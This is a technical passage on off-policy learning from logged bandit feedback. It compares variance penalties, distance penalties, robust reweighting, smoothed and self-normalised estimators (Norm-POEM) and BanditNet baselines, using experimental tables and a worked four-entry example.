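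The search for λ starts from the range in which the logging policy's own score is negative. Swaminathan and Joachims tried values from a millionth of the calibrated value up to the full value, and chose between them using the unpenalised, uncapped estimator on held-out entries. In an earlier set of ten runs on the same four multi-label datasets, they compared POEM with the capped estimator alone, again by the average number of wrong labels per test item.

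| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Capped estimate, whole log per step | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM, whole log per step | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Capped estimate, small batches | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM, small batches | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |

POEM was significantly better than the capped estimate alone in all eight comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely. When each step used the whole log, the capped estimate alone achieved at least 85 per cent of POEM's improvement over the logging policy on three of the datasets, but only about half on TMC, which has the most labels. With small batches on Scene, almost all of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalty may therefore make training easier, as well as correcting the estimate.

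### The penalty on the four-entry log

With the original losses of −2, −1, −1 and −1 and no cap, the CRM scores are:

| Policy | Score | λ = 1 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every logged output | −12.5 + 2.5λ | −10 | 2.5 |
| Give the correct output every time | −5 + 5λ | 0 | 25 |
| Choose at random, as the logging policy did | −1.25 + 0.25λ | −1 | 0.25 |
| Avoid every logged output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

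The correct policy never has the lowest score. Its weighted losses are −20, 0, 0 and 0, and the copier's are −20, −10, −10 and −10, so the copier has both a lower estimate and a lower variance. High variance is a sign that an estimate relies on a few entries, and the copier's estimate relies on all of them.

Up to λ = 5, the copier scores best. Above 5, the logging policy scores better than the copier, but the policy that avoids the log scores better still. Swaminathan and Joachims warn that a λ that is too large leads to this avoidance. Their calibration keeps the logging policy's score negative, which here requires λ to be below 5, the same range in which the copier scores best. The ranges match because multiplying every weight by ten multiplies both the estimate and its standard deviation by ten, so the copier's score is always ten times the logging policy's. Whenever the logging policy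 has a negative score, a learner can improve on it by scaling up all the weights.

A learner that can choose intermediate probabilities can reduce the variance to zero by copying the three wrong outputs with certainty and giving the correct logged output a probability of only 0.5. All four weighted losses are then −10, so the score is −10 for every λ. For any λ above 1, this is the lowest score any policy can reach, so the penalty leads the learner to give less probability to the one output it should prefer. If the other half of the probability goes to a wrong output, the policy's true risk on these inputs is −1.125, which is worse than the copier's −1.25.

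The penalty shrinks with the square root of n, so a log of four entries exaggerates it. In a log of 400 entries with distinct inputs, random choice would give 40 correct outputs on average. With exactly 40, the copier scores about −11 + 0.15λ and the correct policy about −2 + 0.30λ. A given λ makes far less difference than it did with four entries, and the copier scores better until λ reaches about 73.

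### Penalising distance from the logging policy

Another way to keep the variance low is to keep the new policy close to the logging policy. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, derive a penalty for moving away from the logging policy from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee for predictors that make random choices. They treat a policy as a probability distribution over deterministic rules. The policy chooses an output by drawing a rule and following it. The bound depends on how far the learned distribution 𝒬 is from a reference distribution 𝒫, which must be fixed before anyone sees the log. The logging policy meets that condition, so it can serve as the reference.

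For rewards r between 0 and 1, London and Sandler define risk as 1 minus the expected reward and estimate it with a floor τ under the propensities:

$$\hat R_\tau = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{r_i\,h(y_i \mid x_i)}{\max\{p_i, \tau\}}$$

With probability at least 1 − η, every learned distribution then satisfies

$$R \;\le\; \hat R_\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\hat R_\tau - 1 + 1/\tau)\,K}{\tau(n-1)}} + \frac{2K}{\tau(n-1)}$$

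$$K = \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q \,\|\, \mathcal P) + \ln\frac{n}{\eta}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Unlike the covering number in the CRM bound, it differs from policy to policy. For the exponential policies that POEM also uses, it leads to the penalty $λ\lVert θ - θ_0 \rVert^2$, where $θ_0$ is now the logging policy's parameters.

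London and Sandler tested the penalty on two image datasets. The logging policy was trained on 1,000 correctly labelled examples, and the log recorded only whether each label it chose was right. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, POEM chose the right label with probability 0.806 and the distance penalty gave 0.796, but the difference was not significant. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the logging policy scored 0.377, POEM scored 0.334 and the distance penalty scored 0.555. A version that weights the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself reached 0.614. The results were nearly as good when London and Sandler estimated the logging policy's parameters from its logged choices.

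POEM failed on CIFAR-100 even though the losses were on the recommended scale, −1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. But the comparison favours the distance penalty, which pulls the learner towards a logging policy trained on correct labels. London and Sandler found that when the logging policy was worse than random choice, staying close to it did worse than an ordinary penalty on large parameters.

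In the four-entry log, if every input-output pair has its own parameter, the copier and the correct policy are equally far from a uniform logging policy, because both give one output per input a probability of 1. The distance penalty can favour the correct policy only if inputs share features, so that a rule that holds across inputs needs smaller parameter changes than a list of arbitrary choices.

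### Guarding against an unlucky log

Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, reach the variance penalty by another route. They start from the possibility that the log is an unlucky sample. Instead of averaging the capped, weighted losses equally, they consider every reweighting of the entries within a given distance of equal weighting, and score a policy by its worst average. If chi-square divergence measures the distance and the limit ε is small, the worst average is exactly

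$$\hat R^M(h) + \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_h(u)}$$

which is POEM's objective with ε = λ²/n. Other measures of distance give other objectives. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case multiplies the weight of each entry by $\exp(u_i/T)$, so that the costliest entries count for more. A lower temperature T makes the score more pessimistic.

Faury and colleagues repeated the multi-label experiment with this objective, adjusting T during training. Over 20 runs it beat POEM on three of the four datasets, most clearly on RCV1-Topics, where the average number of wrong labels fell from 0.918 to 0.783. POEM did better on Yeast, with 4.535 wrong labels against 4.553. The methods' results converged as the logs grew longer. This agrees with the theory, since all these objectives approach the variance penalty for large n.

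Reweighting the entries does not protect against copying, because it does not change the importance weights within each entry. The copier's weighted losses in the four-entry log are −20, −10, −10 and −10, so no reweighting can raise their average above −10. Nor can any reweighting lower the correct policy's average enough to matter when the distance is the same for both policies. The copier's CRM score rises above −10 when λ is greater than 1, but the score then no longer corresponds to any reweighting of the log.

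### Shrinking large weights smoothly

Later work has returned to the weights themselves. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, use the implicit exploration estimator, which adds a constant γ to every propensity:

$$\hat V(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{h(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i + \gamma}\,r_i$$

Their argument is that the errors of a weighted estimate are lopsided. With non-negative rewards the estimate can be far too high, when a rare output happens to appear with a good reward, but it can never fall below zero. Bounds that guard equally against both kinds of error are therefore more cautious than they need to be. Adding γ biases the estimate towards zero, and this bias takes the place of a separate penalty. For a finite class Π, with probability at least 1 − η, the learned policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy π* by at most

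$$\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\eta)}{\gamma n} + 2\gamma\,C_\gamma(\pi^*)$$

where $C_γ$ is the expected reward of π* with each term divided by $h_0 + γ$. The guarantee does not need a minimum propensity for every output, as most earlier ones did. But if Π contains every rule that assigns one of ten outputs to each of n inputs, $\log|\Pi|/n$ stays at 2.3, and the first term doesn't shrink with a longer log unless γ grows.

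Gabbianelli and colleagues also object that a large enough explicit penalty can favour policies with no observed reward over policies with good but uncertain estimates, as happens in the four-entry log at λ = 6. Their own method never favours a policy with no observed reward when some alternative has a positive estimate. In tests on a letter-recognition dataset, their method worked well over a wide range of γ, and so did putting a floor under the propensities. A method with an explicit penalty was very sensitive to the penalty's setting, because some propensities were as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

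Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derive one bound for a whole family of estimators that includes capping and implicit exploration, then look for the estimator that makes the bound tightest. For losses between −1 and 0 the result is

$$\hat R_\alpha(h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1 - \alpha\,w_i\,\delta_i\big)$$

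As α approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary inverse propensity estimate. For larger α, each further increase in a weight has a smaller effect, but there is no sharp cut-off as there is with a cap. Expanding the logarithm gives the ordinary estimate plus α/2 times the mean of $(w_i δ_i)^2$, plus higher powers. This mean is a second moment rather than a variance, so it is positive even when all the weighted losses are equal. It would therefore penalise the policy that avoided the CRM penalty by making all four weighted losses −10.

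On one dataset with 256 log entries, the bound from logarithmic smoothing differed from the true risk by 36 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the empirical Bernstein bound behind CRM. With 16,384 entries, the figures were 3.5 and 13.8 per cent. In 110 trials of choosing between four policies, using the smoothed estimator never led to a policy worse than the logging policy, while using the ordinary inverse propensity and self-normalised estimates sometimes did. To train policies, Sakhi and colleagues add a penalty for diverging from the logging policy. The resulting policies were about as good as those from implicit exploration and had a better guarantee.

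Two papers extend this work. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) deals with systems that collect a new log after each update. It points out that the single-log method cannot retrain on all past data when a new batch arrives, and that part of that method's bound stays above zero even if the logging policy is already optimal. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) addresses inaccurate propensities and occasional extreme rewards. Its estimator takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, much as the Kullback–Leibler objective of Faury and colleagues does, and the paper reports that it learns better policies than competing methods.

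None of the estimators with explicit formulas here is equivariant. Adding a constant to the losses doesn't change their estimates for the policy that avoids the logged actions, just as it doesn't change the inverse propensity estimate. Logarithmic smoothing isn't equivariant even for the logging policy, whose S is exactly 1. With α = 1, adding 0.5 to each of the four original losses raises the logging policy's estimate by only 0.26.

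The methods give these scores on the four-entry log with its original losses:

| Method | Copy the log | Correct policy | Logging policy | Avoid the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity estimate | −12.5 | −5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Cap, M = 5 | −6.25 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 2 | −7.5 | 5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler reweighting, T = 10 | −11.09 | −0.86 | −1.23 | 0 |
| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.1 | −6.25 | −2.5 | −0.63 | 0 |
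| Logarithmic smoothing, α = 1 | −2.56 | −0.76 | −0.79 | 0 |

Changing the settings of capping, implicit exploration or logarithmic smoothing would not change the winner. Under all three methods, a higher weight on a negative loss can lower the score but never raise it. The copier gives every entry at least as much weight as the correct policy does, so the correct policy cannot score lower. On the recommended scale, with losses of −1, 0, 0 and 0, the two policies tie under every method in the table.

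## Dividing by the sum of the weights

An inverse propensity estimate is the mean weight S times the weighted average of the logged losses. Caps and penalties limit how much a learner gains by raising S. Dividing the estimate by S removes that factor and leaves only the average:

$$\hat R_{SN}(h) = \frac{\hat R(h)}{S(h)} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is the self-normalised estimator, or SNIPS. In the four-entry log, it changes the copier's estimate from −12.5 to −12.5/10 = −1.25 and the correct policy's estimate from −5 to −5/2.5 = −2. Both new estimates equal the policies' true risks on those four inputs, so a learner choosing between the two now picks the correct policy.

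Swaminathan and Joachims describe S as a multiplicative control variate. Since S has an expected value of 1, the true risk equals the expected value of $\hat R$ divided by the expected value of S. The estimator replaces both expected values with sample averages.

The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Swaminathan and Joachims trace it to a 1956 paper by Trotter and Tukey on Monte Carlo sampling. Survey statisticians know it as the Hájek estimator, after work Hájek published in 1971. Kong analysed it in a 1992 technical report on "standardized weights", and Hesterberg reported in 1995 that it tends to be more accurate than the unbiased estimator when the weights fluctuate more than the losses. All of this work estimated a quantity for a fixed target. Swaminathan and Joachims used the estimator as a training objective, where its value also depends on how a learner can change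 the weights.

### Range, shifts and bias

Each entry's share of the total weight, $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, is at least 0, and the shares add up to 1. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the logged losses and can't fall outside their range. Adding C to every loss also adds exactly C to the estimate, so the estimator is equivariant. With 3 added to every loss in the four-entry log, the copier scores 1.75 and the correct policy scores 1, whereas the unnormalised estimates were 17.5 and 2.5. The policy that avoids the whole log had the lowest unnormalised estimate, 0, but its self-normalised estimate is 0/0, which is undefined.

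The derivative shows what a learner gains from changing a single weight:

$$\frac{\partial \hat R_{SN}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\delta_i - \hat R_{SN}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Raising an entry's weight lowers the self-normalised estimate only if that entry's loss is below the current estimate. At the copier's estimate of −1.25, the learner can lower the estimate by raising the weight of the entry with a loss of −2 and by lowering the weights of the three entries with a loss of −1. The unnormalised estimate has derivative $δ_i/n$ with respect to the weight of entry $i$, so when all the losses are negative, raising any weight lowers it.

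In exchange, the estimator is biased on a finite log, although it is consistent. If the logging policy gives every output some probability, the average weighted loss converges to the true risk as the log grows and S converges to 1, so their ratio converges to the true risk. To find the size of the bias, let D be the average of $w_i(δ_i - R)$ over the log. The error of the self-normalised estimate is D/S. Since D has an expected value of zero, subtracting it doesn't change the average error:

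$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{SN}\big] - R = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{S} - 1\right) D\right]$$

Both factors typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so their product shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This argument fails for logs in which S is close to zero and 1/S is huge. London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, deal with those logs separately. Let M be the range of the losses and $σ^2$ the variance of a single weight. When S is at most 1/2, the product is still no larger than M, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of such a log to $4σ^2/n$. When S is above 1/2, 1/S is below 2, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rest. Together these give

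$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{SN}\big] - R \;\le\; \frac{M(6\sigma^2 + 2\sigma)}{n}$$

If the target policy is the logging policy, every weight is 1 and the bias is zero. In the two-output case with propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, where the true risk is 1.8, the self-normalised estimate averages about 1.94 across logs of ten entries, a bias of about 0.14. For logs of 100 entries, the bias is only about 0.01. The bound on the bias is much looser, at 1.6 for ten entries and 0.16 for 100.

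Both results hold for a policy chosen without looking at the log. An estimator can be consistent for each fixed policy and still be inaccurate for the policy that a flexible learner selects using the log.

### When division reduces the variance

For a long log, the variance of each estimator is approximately the following number divided by n:

| | Inverse propensity | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
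| General formula | $\mathbb{E}[w^2δ^2] - R^2$ | $\mathbb{E}[w^2(δ - R)^2]$ |
| Two-output case, losses 3 and 1 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| The same with 10 added to both losses | 112.36 | 1.44 |

Dividing by S makes the estimate worse with the original losses. A log of nine As and one B now gives 2.20 instead of 1.65, and one of seven As and three Bs gives 1.56 instead of 1.95. To first order, dividing by S is the same as subtracting R(S − 1). Here R is 1.8, but the best multiple of S − 1 to subtract is 0.6. With the larger losses, the fluctuations in the weights dominate, as in Hesterberg's condition, and division removes almost all of the variance. The self-normalised estimator is therefore not always more precise, but its precision doesn't depend on the zero point of the loss.

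Trotter and Tukey originally proposed a family of estimators that divide by a mixture of n and the sum of the weights. Khan and Ugander (2023), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, choose the mixture from the data to minimise the large-sample variance. In the two-output case, dividing the inverse propensity estimate by 2/3 + S/3 gives exactly 1.80 for both unbalanced logs. However, no mixture other than full normalisation is equivariant, so a learner could again benefit from a shift in the losses.

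London and colleagues tested self-normalisation on simulated rankings, in which a system displays five of ten items and records clicks at each position. They divided by either a separate mean weight for each position or one mean weight across all positions. They ran 100 trials per setting, with logs of 1,000 to a million entries. As the logs grew, the self-normalised estimators' errors kept falling, while those of the capped estimators levelled off because of bias. With logs of 10,000 entries or more, the version with a mean weight for each position had the lowest error of any method that did not use the simulation's true position effects.

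To estimate the variance from a single log, Swaminathan and Joachims use a standard approximation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(\hat R_{SN}\big) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(\delta_i - \hat R_{SN})^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

If no logged loss is further than Δ from the estimate, this is at most $Δ^2/n_e$, where $n_e$ is the effective sample size. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives the corresponding limit for large samples, $Δ^2(1 + χ^2)/n$, where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. More data can therefore make up for a target policy far from the logging policy, but the amount needed grows with the divergence.

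The formula gives a variance of about 0.047 for the copier (a standard deviation of 0.22) and a variance of 0 for the correct policy. The zero variance reflects a weakness of the approximation. When one entry has all the weight, the estimate equals that entry's loss, so the deviation is zero whatever the loss is.

### Norm-POEM

Norm-POEM is POEM with the self-normalised estimate and its approximate variance in place of the originals:

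$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \left\{\hat R_{SN}(h) + \lambda\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(\hat R_{SN}(h)\big)}\right\}$$

Swaminathan and Joachims keep POEM's exponential policies and its method for choosing settings, and still cap the weights to keep the variance finite. In the four-entry log, the copier scores −1.25 + 0.22λ and the correct policy scores −2 for every λ, so the penalty no longer favours copying. Each training step uses the whole log, because neither the ratio nor its variance is a sum over entries.

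They ran Norm-POEM on the same simulated multi-label logs as POEM, with ten runs per dataset. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item.

| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM, negative losses | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Norm-POEM, negative losses | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM, positive losses | 1.058 | 3.881 | 2.079 | 0.799 |
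| Norm-POEM without the penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |

Norm-POEM made about 13 or 14 per cent fewer errors than POEM on three datasets and about 4 per cent fewer on TMC. All four differences were statistically significant. Norm-POEM still outperformed POEM when Swaminathan and Joachims added an ordinary penalty on large parameters to both methods. In a single run on Yeast, it did better at every log size they tried, from one pass through the training items to 256 passes.

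Shifting the losses barely affected the results, although POEM had failed badly on TMC when the losses were positive. The small differences must come from the training procedure, since the estimator is exactly equivariant.

The mean weight after training was also much closer to 1. On TMC it was 0.941 with positive losses and 0.938 with negative ones, compared with 0.000 and 2.802 for POEM. On LYRL it was 0.945 in both cases, and across all four datasets it stayed between 0.821 and 0.981. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the self-normalised estimate unchanged, so training on it neither holds S near 1 nor pushes it up or down.

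Swaminathan and Joachims take these values as evidence that Norm-POEM does better because it controls propensity overfitting. The results with positive losses strongly support this explanation. The evidence from negative losses is weaker, because normalisation helped far less on TMC than on LYRL even though POEM's mean weight was much further from 1 on TMC.

Norm-POEM's improvement over POEM on Yeast also varied widely across the ten runs that Swaminathan and Joachims reported in their reply to the reviewers. In the fifth run, Norm-POEM got 4.359 labels wrong and POEM got 4.206 wrong, although they wrote that Norm-POEM beat POEM on every run. Nearly all of the improvement came from the five runs with the best logging policies, in which Norm-POEM averaged 3.37 wrong labels and POEM 4.59. In the other five runs, the averages were 4.39 and 4.45. Swaminathan and Joachims attribute much of the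 variability to the logging policy, which differed from run to run, but they do not explain why the results fall into two groups.

Removing the variance penalty raised the number of errors by less than 3 per cent on three datasets, but on TMC the number rose from 2.072 to 3.609, which is worse than the logging policy. Normalisation therefore does not replace the penalty. It removes the gain from changing S, but an estimate can still depend mainly on a few entries that have large weights and, by luck, low losses. TMC has far more possible outputs than the other datasets, which probably makes this more likely.

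Norm-POEM trained faster than POEM when both used the L-BFGS optimiser, although each of its steps takes slightly more computation. On TMC it took 228 seconds and POEM took 717, and on LYRL it took 143 seconds and POEM took 617. On the two small datasets it took 7 to 11 seconds, compared with 78 to 99 for POEM. Swaminathan and Joachims found that Norm-POEM needed fewer steps and ended with much smaller parameters. Unlike POEM, it raises a logged output's probability only if that output's loss is low relative to the others. Ordinary training on the correct labels was faster still, at 89 seconds on TMC and 72 on LYRL.

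### Why the usual bounds fail

The bound behind CRM applies to an average of independent terms. In an inverse propensity estimate, each entry contributes $δ_i w_i/n$, which doesn't depend on any other entry. In a self-normalised estimate, the contribution is $δ_i w_i/\sum_j w_j$, so replacing one entry changes the denominator of every term. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities, the standard tools for such bounds, require independent terms. Norm-POEM uses the form of the CRM objective, but Swaminathan and Joachims had proved the bound only for the capped, unnormalised estimate.

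Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, avoid the problem by measuring how much the whole estimate moves when a single entry changes. They work with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose we replace entry k by a fresh draw from the logging policy. The estimate can move by at most the entry's old share of the total weight plus its new share. Squaring this limit, adding it up over the entries and averaging over the draws not yet fixed gives a measure of sensitivity:

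$$G = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[(s_k + s_k')^2 \,\big|\, w_1,\dots,w_k,\; x_1,\dots,x_n\big]$$

$$s_k = \frac{w_k}{Z}, \qquad s_k' = \frac{w_k'}{Z - w_k + w_k'}$$

Here $s_k$ and $s_k'$ are the old and new shares, Z is the sum of the weights and $w_k'$ is the replacement weight. G is small when every entry has a small share of the weight, much as 1/$n_e$ is. An inequality of the Efron–Stein type, which limits the fluctuations of a function of independent inputs by its sensitivity to each input, then replaces Bernstein's. If $\bar G$ is the average of G for the given contexts, the estimate is above its own expected value by at most

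$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\,(G + \bar G)\left(t + \tfrac12 \ln\big(1 + G/\bar G\big)\right)}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, for any t of 2 or more.

This still leaves the bias and the random choice of contexts. Kuzborskij and colleagues handle the bias with a factor B between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the sum of the weights rarely falls far below n. Hoeffding's inequality covers the contexts, which are independent of one another. The true value V(h) then satisfies, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t}$,

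$$V(h) \;\ge\; B\,\big(\hat V_{SN}(h) - \varepsilon\big) - \sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}$$

where any negative quantity counts as zero. G, $\bar G$ and B depend only on the weights and not on the rewards. To compute them, one repeatedly draws new outputs from the logging policy for the logged contexts and recalculates the weights. The log's recorded propensities aren't enough for this, because the simulation needs the logging policy's probabilities for outputs it did not choose.

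The bound needs no cap on the weights, but it is conservative. Even if the target policy is the logging policy and the log has 10,000 entries, ε is about 0.08 at 95 per cent confidence. For a deterministic target policy, such as the correct policy in the four-entry example, the bound is zero for a log of any length, because there is always some chance that every weight is zero. This makes the average that defines B infinite, and so B is zero.

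Kuzborskij and colleagues also had to repair their proof. Their 2021 abstract relies on Harris' inequality to control the bias. The inequality would apply if raising the weights could never lower the weighted sum of rewards, but a different weight means a different output, which may earn a different reward. The corrected version of March 2022 assumes that exactly one output per context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, as in classification with a single right label. Whether the original step holds for general rewards is still an open problem. The repair lowers B, by a few percentage points in most of their experiments. On the smallest dataset, with 1,484 items, B for one policy fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

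They tested the bound by using it to choose between three policies: a nearly ideal one, one trained on the inverse propensity estimate and one trained on the self-normalised estimate. The logging policy was faulty on two of the actions. On simulated logs of 5,000 entries, the policy with the highest lower bound was the best one in all ten trials, and its average reward was 1.000. Choosing by a bound for weights with a constant added to the propensities, as in implicit exploration, gave an average reward of 0.710 with 5,000 entries and 0.900 with 20,000. A simpler bound for the self-normalised estimator, based on Chebyshev's inequality, was too loose to select any policy.

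On each of eight real classification datasets, selecting policies with the new bound gave an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, within 0.01 of the best method. Selecting them by a doubly robust estimate without a confidence bound gave averages from 0.21 to 0.91. Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude that one should select policies by a lower bound rather than by the estimate alone. On two of the datasets, though, they had to raise the permitted error probability from 1 to 5 per cent because every bound was vacuous at 1 per cent.

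The guarantee extends to a choice between N policies fixed in advance simply by replacing t with t + ln N. It doesn't cover training, which searches a continuous family of policies. Kuzborskij and colleagues suggest a PAC-Bayesian version that would hold for all distributions over policies at once, but they leave training policies by maximising such a bound to future work.

Later results cover related estimators. *BR-SNIS* (2022) proves a bound for a less biased variant of self-normalised importance sampling. The probability of exceeding a given error falls exponentially with the number of draws, as it does for an average of independent terms, but the proof involves a constant of about 110,000, so a useful guarantee would require an enormous sample. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) is more relevant to training because its bounds hold simultaneously for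 every policy in a class. They apply to importance-weighted estimates of the whole distribution of outcomes, not just its average, and depend on the observed weights instead of the largest possible weight.

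## Subtracting a baseline instead of dividing

Norm-POEM uses the whole log for every training step, which is practical for small models but not for deep neural networks. Deep networks train by stochastic gradient descent on small random batches of entries. The batch gradient (how the objective changes with each parameter) must be unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the gradient for the whole log. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) proves that the self-normalised estimate has no unbiased batch gradient. The paper's method, BanditNet, replaces the division with a baseline, a constant that it subtracts from every loss before weighting.

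### Why small batches fail

The inverse propensity estimate is an average with one term, $δ_i w_i$, for each entry, so the gradient of a single term chosen at random has the right average. Suppose some function g did the same for the self-normalised estimate. Then for every log of n + 1 entries $z_1, \dots, z_{n+1}$ we would have

$$\nabla \hat R_{SN} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} g(z_i)$$

Now compare two logs, D′ and D″, that share their first n entries and end with different ones, z′ and z″. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the shared terms:

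$$\nabla \hat R_{SN}(D') - \nabla \hat R_{SN}(D'') = \frac{g(z') - g(z'')}{n+1}$$

The right-hand side depends only on z′ and z″, but the left-hand side also depends on the shared entries, because their weights are part of the sum that divides every term. The equation therefore can't hold for every log, so no such g exists.

The four-entry log shows how large the error can be. With a batch of one, the gradient is always zero, because the weight cancels and the estimate equals that entry's loss whatever the policy does. With batches of two and all weights equal to 1, the average gradient with respect to the weights has the right direction but is a third too small. When the weights differ, the direction is also wrong. For example, if the second entry has a weight of 3 and the others 1, the second and third weights have the same derivative on the whole log, but averaged over batches of two,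 the third weight's derivative is four times the second's.

### From a ratio to a baseline

Let S* be the mean weight of the policy with the lowest self-normalised estimate. All policies with this mean weight have the same denominator, so the one with the lowest ratio is the one with the lowest numerator. If we knew S*, we could therefore solve

$$\min_h \hat R(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(h) = S^*$$

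We don't know S*, but it is a single number, so we could try several values $S_1, \dots, S_k$, solve the problem for each, and keep the solution with the lowest ratio of $\hat R$ to S.

The constraint still involves the whole log. The usual way to handle one is to form the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

$$L(h,\lambda) = \hat R(h) - \lambda\big(S(h) - S_j\big)$$

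$$\phantom{L(h,\lambda)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\delta_i - \lambda)\,w_i + \lambda S_j$$

Ordinarily one would fix $S_j$ and look for the λ at which the best policy satisfies the constraint. Joachims and colleagues reverse this. They fix λ, find the best policy, and then calculate its mean weight. With λ fixed, the last term is a constant and drops out:

$$\hat h_\lambda = \arg\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\delta_i - \lambda)\,w_i$$

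This is the inverse propensity estimate with λ subtracted from every loss, so the multiplier λ is a baseline. The objective is again a sum over log entries, so a batch step only has to multiply the gradient of each $h(y_i \mid x_i)$ by $(δ_i - λ)/p_i$. BanditNet trains one network for each of several values of λ, calculates each trained network's self-normalised estimate on the whole log, and keeps the network with the lowest estimate.

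A higher λ always leads to a solution with a higher mean weight, unless the same policies are optimal for both values. Let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be the best policies for $λ_a < λ_b$. Each scores better than the other on its own objective:

$$\hat R(h_a) - \lambda_a S(h_a) < \hat R(h_b) - \lambda_a S(h_b)$$

$$\hat R(h_b) - \lambda_b S(h_b) < \hat R(h_a) - \lambda_b S(h_a)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the estimates and leaves $(λ_b - λ_a)(S(h_b) - S(h_a)) > 0$. One can therefore steer the search by raising λ when S is too low and lowering it when S is too high.

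Joachims and colleagues also work out how far from 1 the search needs to go. If no propensity is below p, the policy with the lowest true risk has a mean weight outside 1 ± ε with probability at most $2\exp(-2nε^2p^2)$. With 50,000 entries and a smallest propensity of 0.1, that policy's mean weight falls outside 0.9 to 1.1 with probability below one in 10,000. For the four-entry log the bound is useless, because it exceeds 1 for any ε below 2.9. Joachims and colleagues also note that the bound holds for any single policy, but a flexible class is still likely to contain some policy whose mean weight is far from 1.

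Baselines were already common in reinforcement learning, where they have a different effect. REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm, draws new outputs from the current policy at every step. The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The constant affects only the variance, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) derives the constant that minimises it. But on a fixed log, subtracting a constant can change which policy training selects. Studies that train language models on samples from another policy, including *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026), have also found that a baseline does more than reduce variance.

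### Baselines on the four-entry log

In the four-entry log, where only the first output is correct, four baselines lead to these solutions:

| λ | Losses after subtraction | Policy with the lowest score | S | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, −1, −1, −1 | Copy every logged output | 10 | −1.25 |
| −1.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Raise only the correct output | 2.5 | −2 |
| −2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Any policy that avoids the three wrong outputs | 0 to 2.5 | −2, or undefined if S = 0 |
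| −3 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | Avoid every logged output | 0 | Undefined |

These baselines shift the losses by the same amounts as before, so avoiding the log ties with the correct policy at λ = −2 and beats it at λ = −3. BanditNet would keep the solution for λ = −1.5 because it has the lowest self-normalised estimate of the solutions that training can reliably find. Any other λ between −2 and −1 would give the same result.

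Since $\hat R = S \hat R_{SN}$, the training objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\delta_i - \lambda)\,w_i = S(h)\,\big(\hat R_{SN}(h) - \lambda\big)$$

BanditNet's objective therefore still contains S. Raising all of a policy's weights improves the objective if the policy's self-normalised estimate is below λ and worsens it if the estimate is above λ. A good λ lies between the estimates of the better and worse policies, so that only the better ones gain from a higher S.

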